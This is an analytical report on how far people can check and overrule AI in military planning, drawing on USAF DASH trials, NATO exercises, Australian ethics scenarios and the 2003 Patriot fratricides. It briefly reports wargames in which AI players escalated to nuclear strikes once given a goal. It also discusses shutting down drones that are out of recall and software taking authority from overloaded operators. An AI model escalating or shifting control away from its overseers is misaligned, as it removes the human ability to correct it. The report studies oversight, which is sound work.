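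Even a well-designed test would need many games. Suppose half of all games end in shooting when the weapon fires by itself, and human approval would reduce this to 30 per cent. To have a four in five chance of detecting even this large a benefit, organisers would need about 90 games with approval and 90 without. With teams the size of the Stanford-Hoover ones, that means about 800 players, or twice as many if people also play the opposing side.

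Few organisers come close to this. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* notes that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, because games are expensive. The article also reports a few games of its own with AI players, in which the two sides avoided war until one received an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear strikes occurred. If a line in the briefing can affect human players as much, a game that changes both the autonomy setting and the players' goals will show little about the effect of either.

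A single game can still disprove a claim that something can't happen. In RAND's game, the players who relied more on human judgment sank the submarine, which counts against the idea, which governments sometimes imply, that a human decision is itself a safeguard against escalation.

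## Allied trials of AI-assisted staffs: speed and quality

Few players in those wargames worked against a clock, but military staffs in trials usually do, because the organisers most want to measure speed. The best documented trials are a US Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the people who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. The Air Force then compares what people produce without the tools to what people or machines produce with them.

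In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against each object they encountered. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account. The crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with prototype software. On average, they decided in a seventh of the time with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Because the unaided scenario came first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

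DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to the Air Force release in MilitarySpot's *Air Force Using AI in Complex Battlespaces* (2025), machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human teams, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

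The Air Force has given differing accounts of how much faster the software was than people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. From these figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option. Per batch, it was 120 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the figure at 16 times. Ten options against three is also far less than a 30-fold increase. The officers were probably describing different tasks or tools, so none of these numbers should be used in a planning model without a definition of what it measures.

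Claude added that some of the machine's options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss a mistake like this, because the rest of the plan may be sound.

The third round, in September 2025, added British operators and had people and machines propose whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that evaluators considered 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

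### The best tool against typical people

This comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The Air Force has not published the average tool's score, the best human team's score, or how many options each percentage is based on.

The 97 per cent could be partly luck, because it is the best result among seven software teams. Suppose, with invented figures, that all seven tools produced workable plans 90 per cent of the time and that evaluators judged 33 plans from each. The best tool would then score at least 97 per cent about two times in three by luck alone. This effect would largely disappear with hundreds of plans per tool, and in any case it could not explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent.

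Ohlund described more important differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had standardized all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something its software could use. The published time of less than a minute evidently excludes this work. People received the same briefing of about 20 pages and often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

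The organisers deliberately put participants under pressure. They gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, although most had trained for air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the performance data they knew from their real networks.

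The 48 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how well a trained staff plans its usual work, though it may be fair for a tired staff facing an unfamiliar problem, as happens in war. In the first two rounds, which covered narrower tasks, the organisers found people and machines about equally accurate.

The third round was also a weak test for the mistake Claude had described. Its simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent without showing that it would keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

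Other units have been less impressed with AI planning. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that large language models do not really understand three-dimensional space and so are not good at developing courses of action. Wilcox and Metcalf report that language models had similar trouble with calculation and geography in experiments with US Army staff officers. These findings concern language models in general, whereas the DASH teams built software for one narrow job. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

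"Viable" here also means only that a plan could work with the fuel, aircraft and weapons available. A viable plan may still attack the wrong building, so the 3 per cent figure is not p, the chance of a wrongful engagement used in the decision model.

### Generation time and review time

Most of the DASH figures measure the time from receiving a problem to having options on the screen. Override rules govern the time then spent reviewing those options. The Air Force has not published how long its operators took to check an option or how often they rejected one.

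A team that builds a plan in 19 minutes does some of its checking along the way, since whoever works out the fuel learns whether there is enough. An officer who receives a finished plan still has to find that out. In an article on how AI could shrink headquarters, War on the Rocks calls reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed a fundamentally different cognitive task from building one. The time that matters to a commander is therefore:

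time to a decision = generation time + (options reviewed × review time for each)

If the software takes one minute, it saves time over the 19-minute team only when review takes less than 18 minutes. That leaves under six minutes per option if there are three options, and under 108 seconds if there are ten. The comparison is slightly biased against the software because it leaves out the time a careful commander would spend reviewing a human team's plan, though the commander could question the people who wrote that plan.

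An officer could not review every solution at the pace of DASH 2. Spending 20 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would take more than 33 hours for one hour's output. Nobody expects a full review, because the tools rank their options and usually give reasons for the ranking, as Collins notes. But the 6,000 solutions covered 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, so an officer who reads the top three and approves one has not checked whether the software was right to rank about 297 others lower.

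Ohlund argues that having so many options helps because a commander who has already explored them can switch when the situation changes. For example, a bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and support needs. The benefit depends on whether the commander can quickly grasp how the options differ, and even three hundred options would not help if they all relied on the same flawed assumption.

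How accurate the software has to be also depends on how well people check its recommendations. In one DASH 2 case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At the 70 per cent rate, reviewers who accepted every valid option would have to catch about 93 per cent of the flawed ones for 97 per cent of the accepted options to be valid. The civilians and cadets in the aircraft experiments fell far short of this, although their task was quite different.

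If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, an officer who approves every plan unread will also be right 97 per cent of the time, so the quality of the final plans cannot show whether anyone is checking them. To find out, the organisers would need to count the plans that officers rejected and record which were flawed and which were sound.

### Whether trust followed accuracy

Henley writes that trust in AI steadily increased during the third round. The evidence is a statement by Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical but came to trust the AI more after finding that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. The official account of the first round describes the evidence that operators had become more confident in their decisions as "anecdotal".

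Nguyen's increased trust in the tool sounds sensible, since she treated its output as a draft. But that trust would be automation bias if the tool was one of the weaker ones.

The Air Force could quite easily have tested whether operators' trust followed accuracy, because it had seven tools of presumably different quality. Operators could have rated their confidence in each option before the evaluators scored it. The Air Force could then have checked whether they relied more on the 97 per cent tool than on the worst one. The service's human performance researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second round and may well have an answer, but the published results do not include one.

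Operators also helped developers refine the tools during the trials. This probably improved the software, but it may have biased the operators in its favor, so their opinions are weak evidence of how a crew given the finished product will behave.

The clearest refusal on record comes from an older programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The War Zone mentions tests in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The incident can't be classed as algorithm aversion or good judgment without knowing whether he was right.

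### Linking the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of the functions from earlier rounds in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what actions to take against a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could carry them out, and a third built the supporting plan. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that tools from competing companies exchanged data successfully. Airmen and members of the Space Force tested the software's logic and gave criticism to developers sitting directly behind them. Four allied nations observed but did not take part.

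Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, this falls to about 73 per cent. An officer who sees only the final plan may have trouble tracing a fault to the first step, particularly if the later steps processed the bad input correctly. Reviewing the output between steps would help, but it would make the process slower.

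In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle management programmes, had recommended starting with simpler, narrow tasks for the AI. Operators would then still have a good intuition for what the results should look like and could second-guess them. Linking three tools makes the results harder to second-guess, even if each task remains narrow.

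The data from MASH are still limited. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing but early trends showed a significant acceleration in decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. The team had also had a week's practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

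In another DASH round in July 2026, the designers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is a promising test of human override, because a plan that was lawful when the software produced it may break the new rules ten minutes later, and someone has to notice. Software recorded each trial, with and without the companies' tools. The official account gives no results for speed or accuracy and does not say whether anyone caught an outdated plan.

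### NATO and army exercises

On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested large language models in a wargame, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes how the models applied the rules, helped players, ran a faction and generated scenarios. When the AI played a complete game alone, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When people played alongside it in the next phase, it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. The organisers then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

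As in Las Vegas, the software improved once people had prepared its material. The first phase also shows why a fluent account of events is poor evidence that the events followed the rules. In research on override, an AI umpire's mistake could make a good human decision look bad. The centre has not published how often players challenged a ruling or who settled those challenges.

In the two US Army War College exercises, the AI advised officers, who were free to ignore it. The only evidence on refusals is the team member's defence of the flawed Pacific plan and the students' milder response to the cyberattack. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners deliberately break a model in training before they use it in operations, to see its limits for themselves. That would also produce counts of caught and missed errors, which these exercises lack.

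In 2026, the British-led exercise Arrcade Strike put a NATO corps headquarters on disused platforms at Charing Cross Underground station in London. The British Army's *Deep Underground* says the exercise tested the headquarters' ability to command operations involving around 100,000 personnel. The headquarters used AI to process large flows of data and automate target options through a system called ASGARD, according to Particle.news' *Charing Cross Turned Into Subterranean NATO HQ*, a brief news summary. The aim was to cut planning cycles from days to hours. ASGARD still needed security accreditation. The public accounts don't mention how many of its options the staff refused.

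In October 2026, the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. The corps had already used Maven to coordinate multinational planning in a 2025 exercise that included a British division, according to the US Army's *III Armored Corps concludes Warfighter 25-4, assuring readiness, allied strength*. Few details of the 2026 trial are public. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) notes that the Army did not report any case of AI letting exercise material leak into real operations.

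The same article gives a hypothetical example that applies to any staff using several AI tools. One assistant summarises a report of a missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third proposes a response based on the briefing. The officer sees three consistent documents, all derived from one report that may be false. Giving the officer more time would not help much unless the screen also showed where each claim came from.

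| Trial | What the AI did | Who could overrule it | Published data on overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH and MASH | Proposed actions, weapons and plans | Battle managers, who kept the final decision | None |
| Frontlines of Rasputitsa | Applied rules, helped players, ran a faction | Not specified | None |
| War College exercises | Proposed plans and policies | The officers and students using it | Two anecdotes |
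| Arrcade Strike | Processed data and produced target options | Presumably the headquarters staff | None |
| III Armored Corps, 2026 | Supported planning | Not specified | None |

In another allied test, in November 2025, the Air Force tried out AI tools for targeting and changing missions already under way. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand personnel took part. Allies therefore have plenty of shared experience with the software, but they have published almost nothing on whether, for instance, British and American officers refuse the same recommendations. They would need to know this before sharing an override rule.

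### Where the saved time went

When software cuts an hour of planning to ten minutes, the staff can use the other 50 minutes to check the plan or to plan five more operations, or the headquarters can manage with fewer people. All three count as efficiency, but only checking the plan adds to human review.

Several participants said they hoped for more human judgment. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force said that AI could free up time for the human aspects of warfare. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force laboratory's work on the July 2026 round, said the event had shown that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources. Neither of them gave a measurement of what people did with the time.

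The figures the organisers chose to publish suggest higher output. Sochia's team used the hour for five or six taskings instead of one. Ohlund welcomed the thousands of options in DASH 2 because they would let commanders carry out multiple attacks at once. The organisers counted it as a success that the software in the first round responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people alone.

Army leaders in Europe talk about targeting in the same way. *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep* (DeCamp, 2026) reports on a December 2026 conference at which Major General Christopher Norrie said that AI had reduced the time for some work from days and weeks to minutes. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said that the Army would have to handle 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia, and that no convention centre could hold enough analysts to do it.

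Faster planning has a reasonable military justification. A force facing a large invasion may lose if it strikes too slowly. A headquarters that finishes its plan early also gives subordinate units more time to think about their own plans, and a trial confined to one staff would not record that use of human judgment.

An army that needs speed can still choose how much review each target gets. Fifteen hundred targets a day is one every 58 seconds. Ten minutes of human review for each would take 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Twice as many people would keep queues short and allow for breaks. An hour for each target would take about 188 people, before allowing for queues and breaks. These are large teams, and they would need the expertise and authority to refuse a target, but an army could find them if it wanted to.

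Some planners hope to use AI to make staffs smaller. War on the Rocks supports this because a smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find, but argues that the cuts should fall mainly on people who produce information, not on those with the experience to challenge it. The US Army is developing tools that could force this choice. Its experimental planning system COA-GPT, which it took to a large exercise in California in July 2026, is meant to reduce planning from days or hours to seconds. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* lists the effect on planning staffs' responsibilities as a subject for future research. If the Army cuts those staffs before that research is done, it may lose the people who could have checked the AI's work.

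## Scenario exercises that test an ethical framework

Trials such as DASH assess how fast a staff works and how good its plans are, because both are fairly easy to measure. Governments have also promised that their military AI will be responsible and governable, but it is less obvious what would break that promise. "The commander remains responsible" holds whether an operation succeeds or ends in disaster, so no exercise could show it to be false. To test a principle, someone must first decide when it applies, what observable action a person or machine should then take, and how reliably they must take it.

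### From a principle to a pass mark

A scenario exercise can test NATO's principle of governability, which requires that people be able to shut down a misbehaving system. In an invented example, one person supervises several surveillance drones. One drone leaves its assigned area and heads for an airliner route 1,500 metres away at 30 metres a second, so it will get there in 50 seconds. If a recall order takes 2 seconds to arrive and the drone needs 8 seconds to turn, the supervisor has 40 seconds to notice the problem and send the order.

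The trigger is the drone crossing its boundary without an order. The observable act is the supervisor sending the recall and the drone turning back. The pass mark needs both a time and a rate, for instance within 40 seconds on at least 95 per cent of occasions. By Lijo's rule of thumb, organisers would need 60 runs without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A pass mark of 99 per cent would take 300 such runs.

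A supervisor who recalls every drone at the slightest doubt would also pass, so the organisers should count needless recalls too. They should log whether the supervisor failed to notice, noticed but hesitated, or sent an order that the drone did not carry out, because a louder alarm would help only in the first case.

The 40 seconds come from geometry, but someone has to choose the 95 per cent pass mark, and NATO's principle of governability includes no guidance on where to set it. Two governments could both endorse the principle and set pass marks so far apart that the same drone would pass in one country and fail in the other.

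### Australia's five questions

Australia's defence scientists have broken their principles down further than most. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe a framework that came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 participants from 45 organisations. It asks five questions about any military AI system:

- Who is responsible for it?
- How is it controlled?
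- How can it be trusted?
- How can it be used lawfully?
- How are its actions recorded?

Under these questions are 20 topics, from the education of commanders to whether a machine can recognise a red cross or a surrender.

Participants proposed claims on an online platform, voted on them and added evidence for or against. Devitt and colleagues built the topics on claims that had strong supporting evidence and the agreement of more than 80 per cent of voters, and then consulted others in the defence department. This produced a list of topics that most people in the field could accept. It also tended to filter out contested claims, and people disagree about when a person should overrule a machine.

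The method includes three tools. The project team uses a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators, the ethical framework, the experts consulted and the testing. The team records each risk in a risk matrix, with an action, a timeline and a responsible person. For larger projects above a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which must specify how and when the contractor will test the system.

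A project can fail these requirements, for example by leaving the responsible person's name blank. They improve on a bare principle because someone must take responsibility for each risk while the design can still change. But the tools set no standard for operator performance, and the contractor proposes its own tests, so a project could complete all the paperwork for a system that nobody can stop in time.

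### One operator and 17 vehicles

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examined an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research testbed that Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States built together. In a 2018 exercise called Autonomous Warrior, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. A single vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so 17 would usually need about 68 people. If the operator had divided attention equally, each vehicle would have received about three and a half seconds a minute.

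The operator chose a task, called a "play", such as "search an area", and the software proposed a vehicle and a plan. A module called COMPACT checked plans against policies such as airspace limits. Another module, the Authority Pathway, led the operator through nine steps before weapon release, including a commander's authorisation of the target.

The 2018 operators reported faults directly relevant to human control. Without alerts, they sometimes missed critical information. The Authority Pathway failed to update during one weapons engagement. The module that briefs the operator described an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. When several engagements were under way, operators could not always tell which one the Authority Pathway was referring to, so an officer could have completed all nine steps and authorised the wrong shot.

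Operators also had no way to acknowledge a message, which made responsibility very hard to test. If a vehicle went astray after a warning, the logs could not show whether the operator had ignored the warning or never read it.

These faults are the strongest evidence in the study because they emerged when people used the software. But Allied IMPACT was only a research system, and Gaetjens and colleagues expected developers to fix such problems before fielding anything like it.

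### Seven scenarios that nobody played

The rest of the Australian study was analysis and interviews, not a timed game. One full-time researcher worked on it between November 2020 and February 2021, reading documents, watching a demonstration, interviewing specialists and comparing the imagined system with each of the 20 topics. Two of the six specialists were co-authors of the study, and one of them, Kate Devitt, had also led the work on the method. The study's conclusion that the method is comprehensive and effective is therefore not independent.

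The researchers wrote seven scenarios for the areas where they saw serious risks, but testing them was outside the project's scope. In one, an operator has to get a drone to an urgent surveillance task, and the system's route is too slow. A shorter route would briefly cross civilian airspace. Air traffic control has no objection, but COMPACT blocks the route. The operator cannot see which policy caused the block and cannot reach the person who runs COMPACT. The drone takes the slow route and arrives after the mission has ended.

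This scenario could easily become a test. The trigger would be a software restriction that blocks an action the operator believes is permitted. To pass, the operator would have to find out the reason, and someone with authority would have to confirm or lift the restriction, while the shorter route is still useful. Organisers would also need runs in which COMPACT is right, perhaps because an unlisted aircraft is in the way. Otherwise they would reward operators for getting round a safeguard.

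A second scenario concerns software that takes over work when it classifies the operator as overloaded. Operator A is tired, so the system starts assigning vehicles itself and shortens its notifications. It is programmed not to reassign vehicles that A has already sent on minor tasks, so it sends less and less suitable vehicles on important missions, and several of those missions fail. Operator B, who is alert, approves every assignment and does much better.

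Some override rules trigger a review when the machine's confidence drops. In this scenario, the machine's assessment of the operator shifts authority from the operator to the machine, and a busy operator may barely notice. Comparing A and B cannot show that automatic takeover caused the harm, because A was also tired. An experiment could test this by giving equally tired operators the same tasks with and without automatic takeover. The takeover might help or harm, since Inagaki's experiments found that shifting authority between people and machines could improve decisions.

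In a third scenario, a ground robot finds toys in a building, and the system reports that the occupants are probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters but are not sure. The commander trusts the system, which gives no confidence rating, and orders tear gas instead of lethal force. The occupants turn out to be fighters and cause casualties as they leave.

The commander made a commission error, but it is not clear that an exercise should fail the decision to hold back lethal force. If there was a fair chance that children were inside, restraint was reasonable even though it turned out badly. Devitt and colleagues make the general point that a defensible decision under uncertainty can still have a bad outcome. An exercise should therefore score how the commander used the available information, such as whether anyone asked what else the robot had seen. A legal adviser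 might fail the commander because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, an issue the scenario does not raise.

### The changes proposed

Gaetjens and colleagues recommended three policies for the whole defence department. The first would govern the data used in AI. Under the second, commanders and operators would learn how AI systems reach their recommendations and when to trust them, and developers would learn about ethical risk. The third, an accountability framework, would define when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions made by or with AI.

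The accountability framework comes closest to an override rule. It could rank types of decision by risk and require human authorisation above an intervention threshold, though the study does not propose a number for that threshold. The study also raises the question of whether a person should have to step in once the system has made a certain number of decisions alone, even if each carries little risk.

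That second trigger deserves more attention than it usually gets. If each of 17 vehicles prompts one automatic decision every two minutes, the system makes 510 decisions an hour. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in the hour is 1 − 0.999^510, or about 40 per cent. A threshold applied only to single decisions would never trigger human review, because it leaves out this cumulative risk.

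The study offers two ways to assign blame. One spreads responsibility across everyone who contributed to a decision, including designers. The other treats the operator as a commander who answers for the machine's actions, as an officer does for subordinates. The study suggests that this second approach may require giving the operator's post a higher rank. Both approaches risk creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over a machine takes the blame for it.

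The advice for developers includes showing how confident the system is, deciding what a busy operator needs to see, and considering a slower or less accurate algorithm if people can follow its reasoning more easily. These suggestions are sensible, but the scenarios provide little evidence for any particular change. Their authors wrote the endings, so the scenarios show how something could go wrong but not how often it would.

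### A drone beyond recall

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a case study in the same form, a written story followed by an analysis. A drone operator is helping defend a position against armoured personnel carriers. Her drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the link, but it cannot tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones. After a colleague loses contact while flying manually, she switches on the autonomous mode and confirms the target. Her video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. A teammate watching through another drone tells her the carrier has been immobilised.

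The story ends well, but according to the analysis, nobody could have called off the attack after the link failed. The operator would not have known whether the drone was still heading for its target, or what it would do if it lost track of the target. The European Defence Agency concludes that a human in the loop seems impossible in such cases. It recommends a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people settle the rules of engagement and the recovery actions beforehand, such as continuing, aborting, hovering until the link returns or self-destructing.

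This drone fails a strict reading of governability as soon as the signal drops, but it would pass a looser one if it reliably carries out an instruction that someone chose before launch. Organisers could test the looser version by cutting the link at random moments and checking whether the drone does what the operator predicted. They should include runs in which a friendly vehicle drives between the drone and its target, because the choice between "continue" and "abort" matters most then.

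### Responses to an attack on the Baltic states

In the remaining two exercises, participants made or ranked choices. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held as part of a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy experts and scholars considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed.

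Participants tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers followed. They saw economic sanctions as a medium-term tool. They considered the most escalatory option to be a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

The ranking combines several criteria. Sanctions ranked low because they are slow rather than because they are provocative. Kunertova describes the top two responses as both the least escalatory and the most preferred. A commander also needs to know whether a response will work. Jamming is attractive because its effects are reversible, so jamming by mistake does less harm than a wrongful missile launch. But it does little against drones that fly without radio links, and if it fails, the commander may have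 to fire with less time left.

The report recommends that NATO agree on escalation thresholds and response triggers, and predelegate command authority for cases where time is very short. Workshop participants thought that targets, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that it matters little whether an attack uses AI. This suggests that the trigger for a predelegated order should depend on what the drones threaten and where they are.

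The ranking does not show that predelegation would prevent escalation, because nobody compared a crisis in which commanders had advance authority with one in which they had to request it. Organisers could test the recommendation by giving half the groups advance authority to jam and seeing whether those groups stop more drones and whether they also jam civilian aircraft.

### Warnings about bias in a nuclear crisis

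The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders, came closest to running an experiment. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round was a conventional crisis. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added warnings at points where bias might enter a decision, without recommending a choice.

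Pogrebna and Paul conclude that trust in AI was highly selective. Groups welcomed its output when it matched what they already thought and tended to set it aside otherwise. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Participants also gave weight to whoever spoke most confidently.

If this is right, human judgment is harder to test, because a group that rejects an AI's warning may be thinking independently or protecting its first opinion. Counting overrides would not distinguish the two. If the organisers planted errors in the AI's advice, they could compare how often groups rejected sound advice they disliked with how often they accepted unsound advice they liked.

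The workshop cannot show whether the warnings helped. Every group met the three conditions in the same order, so by the third round they had already played the crisis twice. Giving different groups different conditions would have solved this problem, but it would have required more people. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the decisions made in each round. Much of its evidence is participants' opinions about what real leaders would do, which is weaker than a record of the participants' own decisions.

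### One system, several sets of rules

Allied IMPACT joined software from four countries, and one of the Australian scenarios deals with a problem this can cause. Two fictional allies, Dragonia and Aldova, are on a joint mission near a border. The software assigns a Dragonian drone to an Aldovan operator. By law, the drone must follow Dragonia's rules of engagement, which forbid it to operate across the border. The troops it is protecting cross in pursuit of enemy fighters, and it is too late to send another drone. The operator can either break Dragonia's rules or leave the troops to choose between continuing without cover and giving up the mission.

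The mistake happened when the software assigned the drone and nobody checked where it was allowed to go, so more review time at the border would not help much. An exercise should test the moment of assignment. The system offers an operator a foreign drone whose national restrictions rule out part of the likely mission. The operator passes by finding the restriction and arranging a substitute before the troops depend on the drone. If the software hides the restriction, the system has failed, however alert the operator is.

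Allies could settle such conflicts in several ways:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle follows its owner's rules | Respects national law | One operator may have to apply four sets of rules at once |
| Every vehicle follows the strictest partner's rules | Easy to learn | Rules out many missions that most partners would allow |
| The operator asks the owner's government | The owner decides each case | The answer may come too late |
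| The owner grants limited exceptions in advance | Fast | Somebody has to foresee the situation |

The strictest-partner arrangement can rule out many missions. If three allies each allow 80 per cent of a set of missions, and their objections are unrelated, all three allow only 51 per cent. Asking governments can be slow. Kunertova warns that, in the future she considers most plausible, NATO's dependence on national capitals for some cyber operations would delay its response in a crisis. In the border scenario, Dragonia could agree beforehand that a drone on loan may follow friendly troops for up to 10 kilometres with its weapons disabled.

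Differing defaults are particularly dangerous when one ally borrows another's vehicle. If Aldova's drones hover when the link fails but Dragonia's continue an attack, an Aldovan operator may wrongly expect a borrowed Dragonian drone to hover. Organisers could test for this easily by stopping the exercise and asking the operator what each vehicle would do if it lost its signal.

Even a well-trained operator may be unable to find out why a partner's software has blocked an action. Gaetjens and colleagues note that the countries behind Allied IMPACT did not tell one another fully how their components worked, which makes the whole system very hard to test. An update to one component can also break its connection with the rest. A successful test might therefore mean little once one ally changes its software, unless the partners agree to repeat the test.

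None of these exercises had officers from different countries operate a shared system under conflicting national rules. The Australian researchers described the problem clearly but did not test it in an exercise. A realistic version would need each ally's actual restrictions, which some governments may not want to share even with their partners. Invented rules could be used instead if they conflict in the same places as the real ones.

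## Real incidents and recent wars as a check on the exercises

Bad decisions in the games and trials described so far harmed nobody, but crews in real incidents believed they might die if they waited too long. These incidents can show whether the findings about trust, time and information hold under real danger, although they were not controlled experiments designed to isolate a cause.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

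Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks missiles and aircraft, labels them and shoots them down. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard them.

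On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

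The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon fired by itself.

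A minute is twice as long as the frigate's officer had. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had no way of knowing this, and a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them while they waited. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and spent little time on recognising false alarms.

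On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* explains that both batteries used the same kind of equipment and that the command centre acted on their reports. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. The investigation also found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, so it is unclear whether following them would have saved White.

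The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. The board thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot's record looks much safer when measured per sortie than per engagement. It shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 objects that crews fired at in the board's account, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The 18 per cent figure is closer to p in the decision model, the chance that a recommendation is wrong. It is only a rough guide, because a sample of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 per cent and leaves out recommendations that crews refused.

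The rate also differed by label. All nine real threats were ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was the only one of the 11 labeled an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry said the software's criteria for that label covered weapons from all over the world and should have been much narrower, given the weapons Iraq was known to have. A rule could have required more evidence for this label than for the ballistic missile label.

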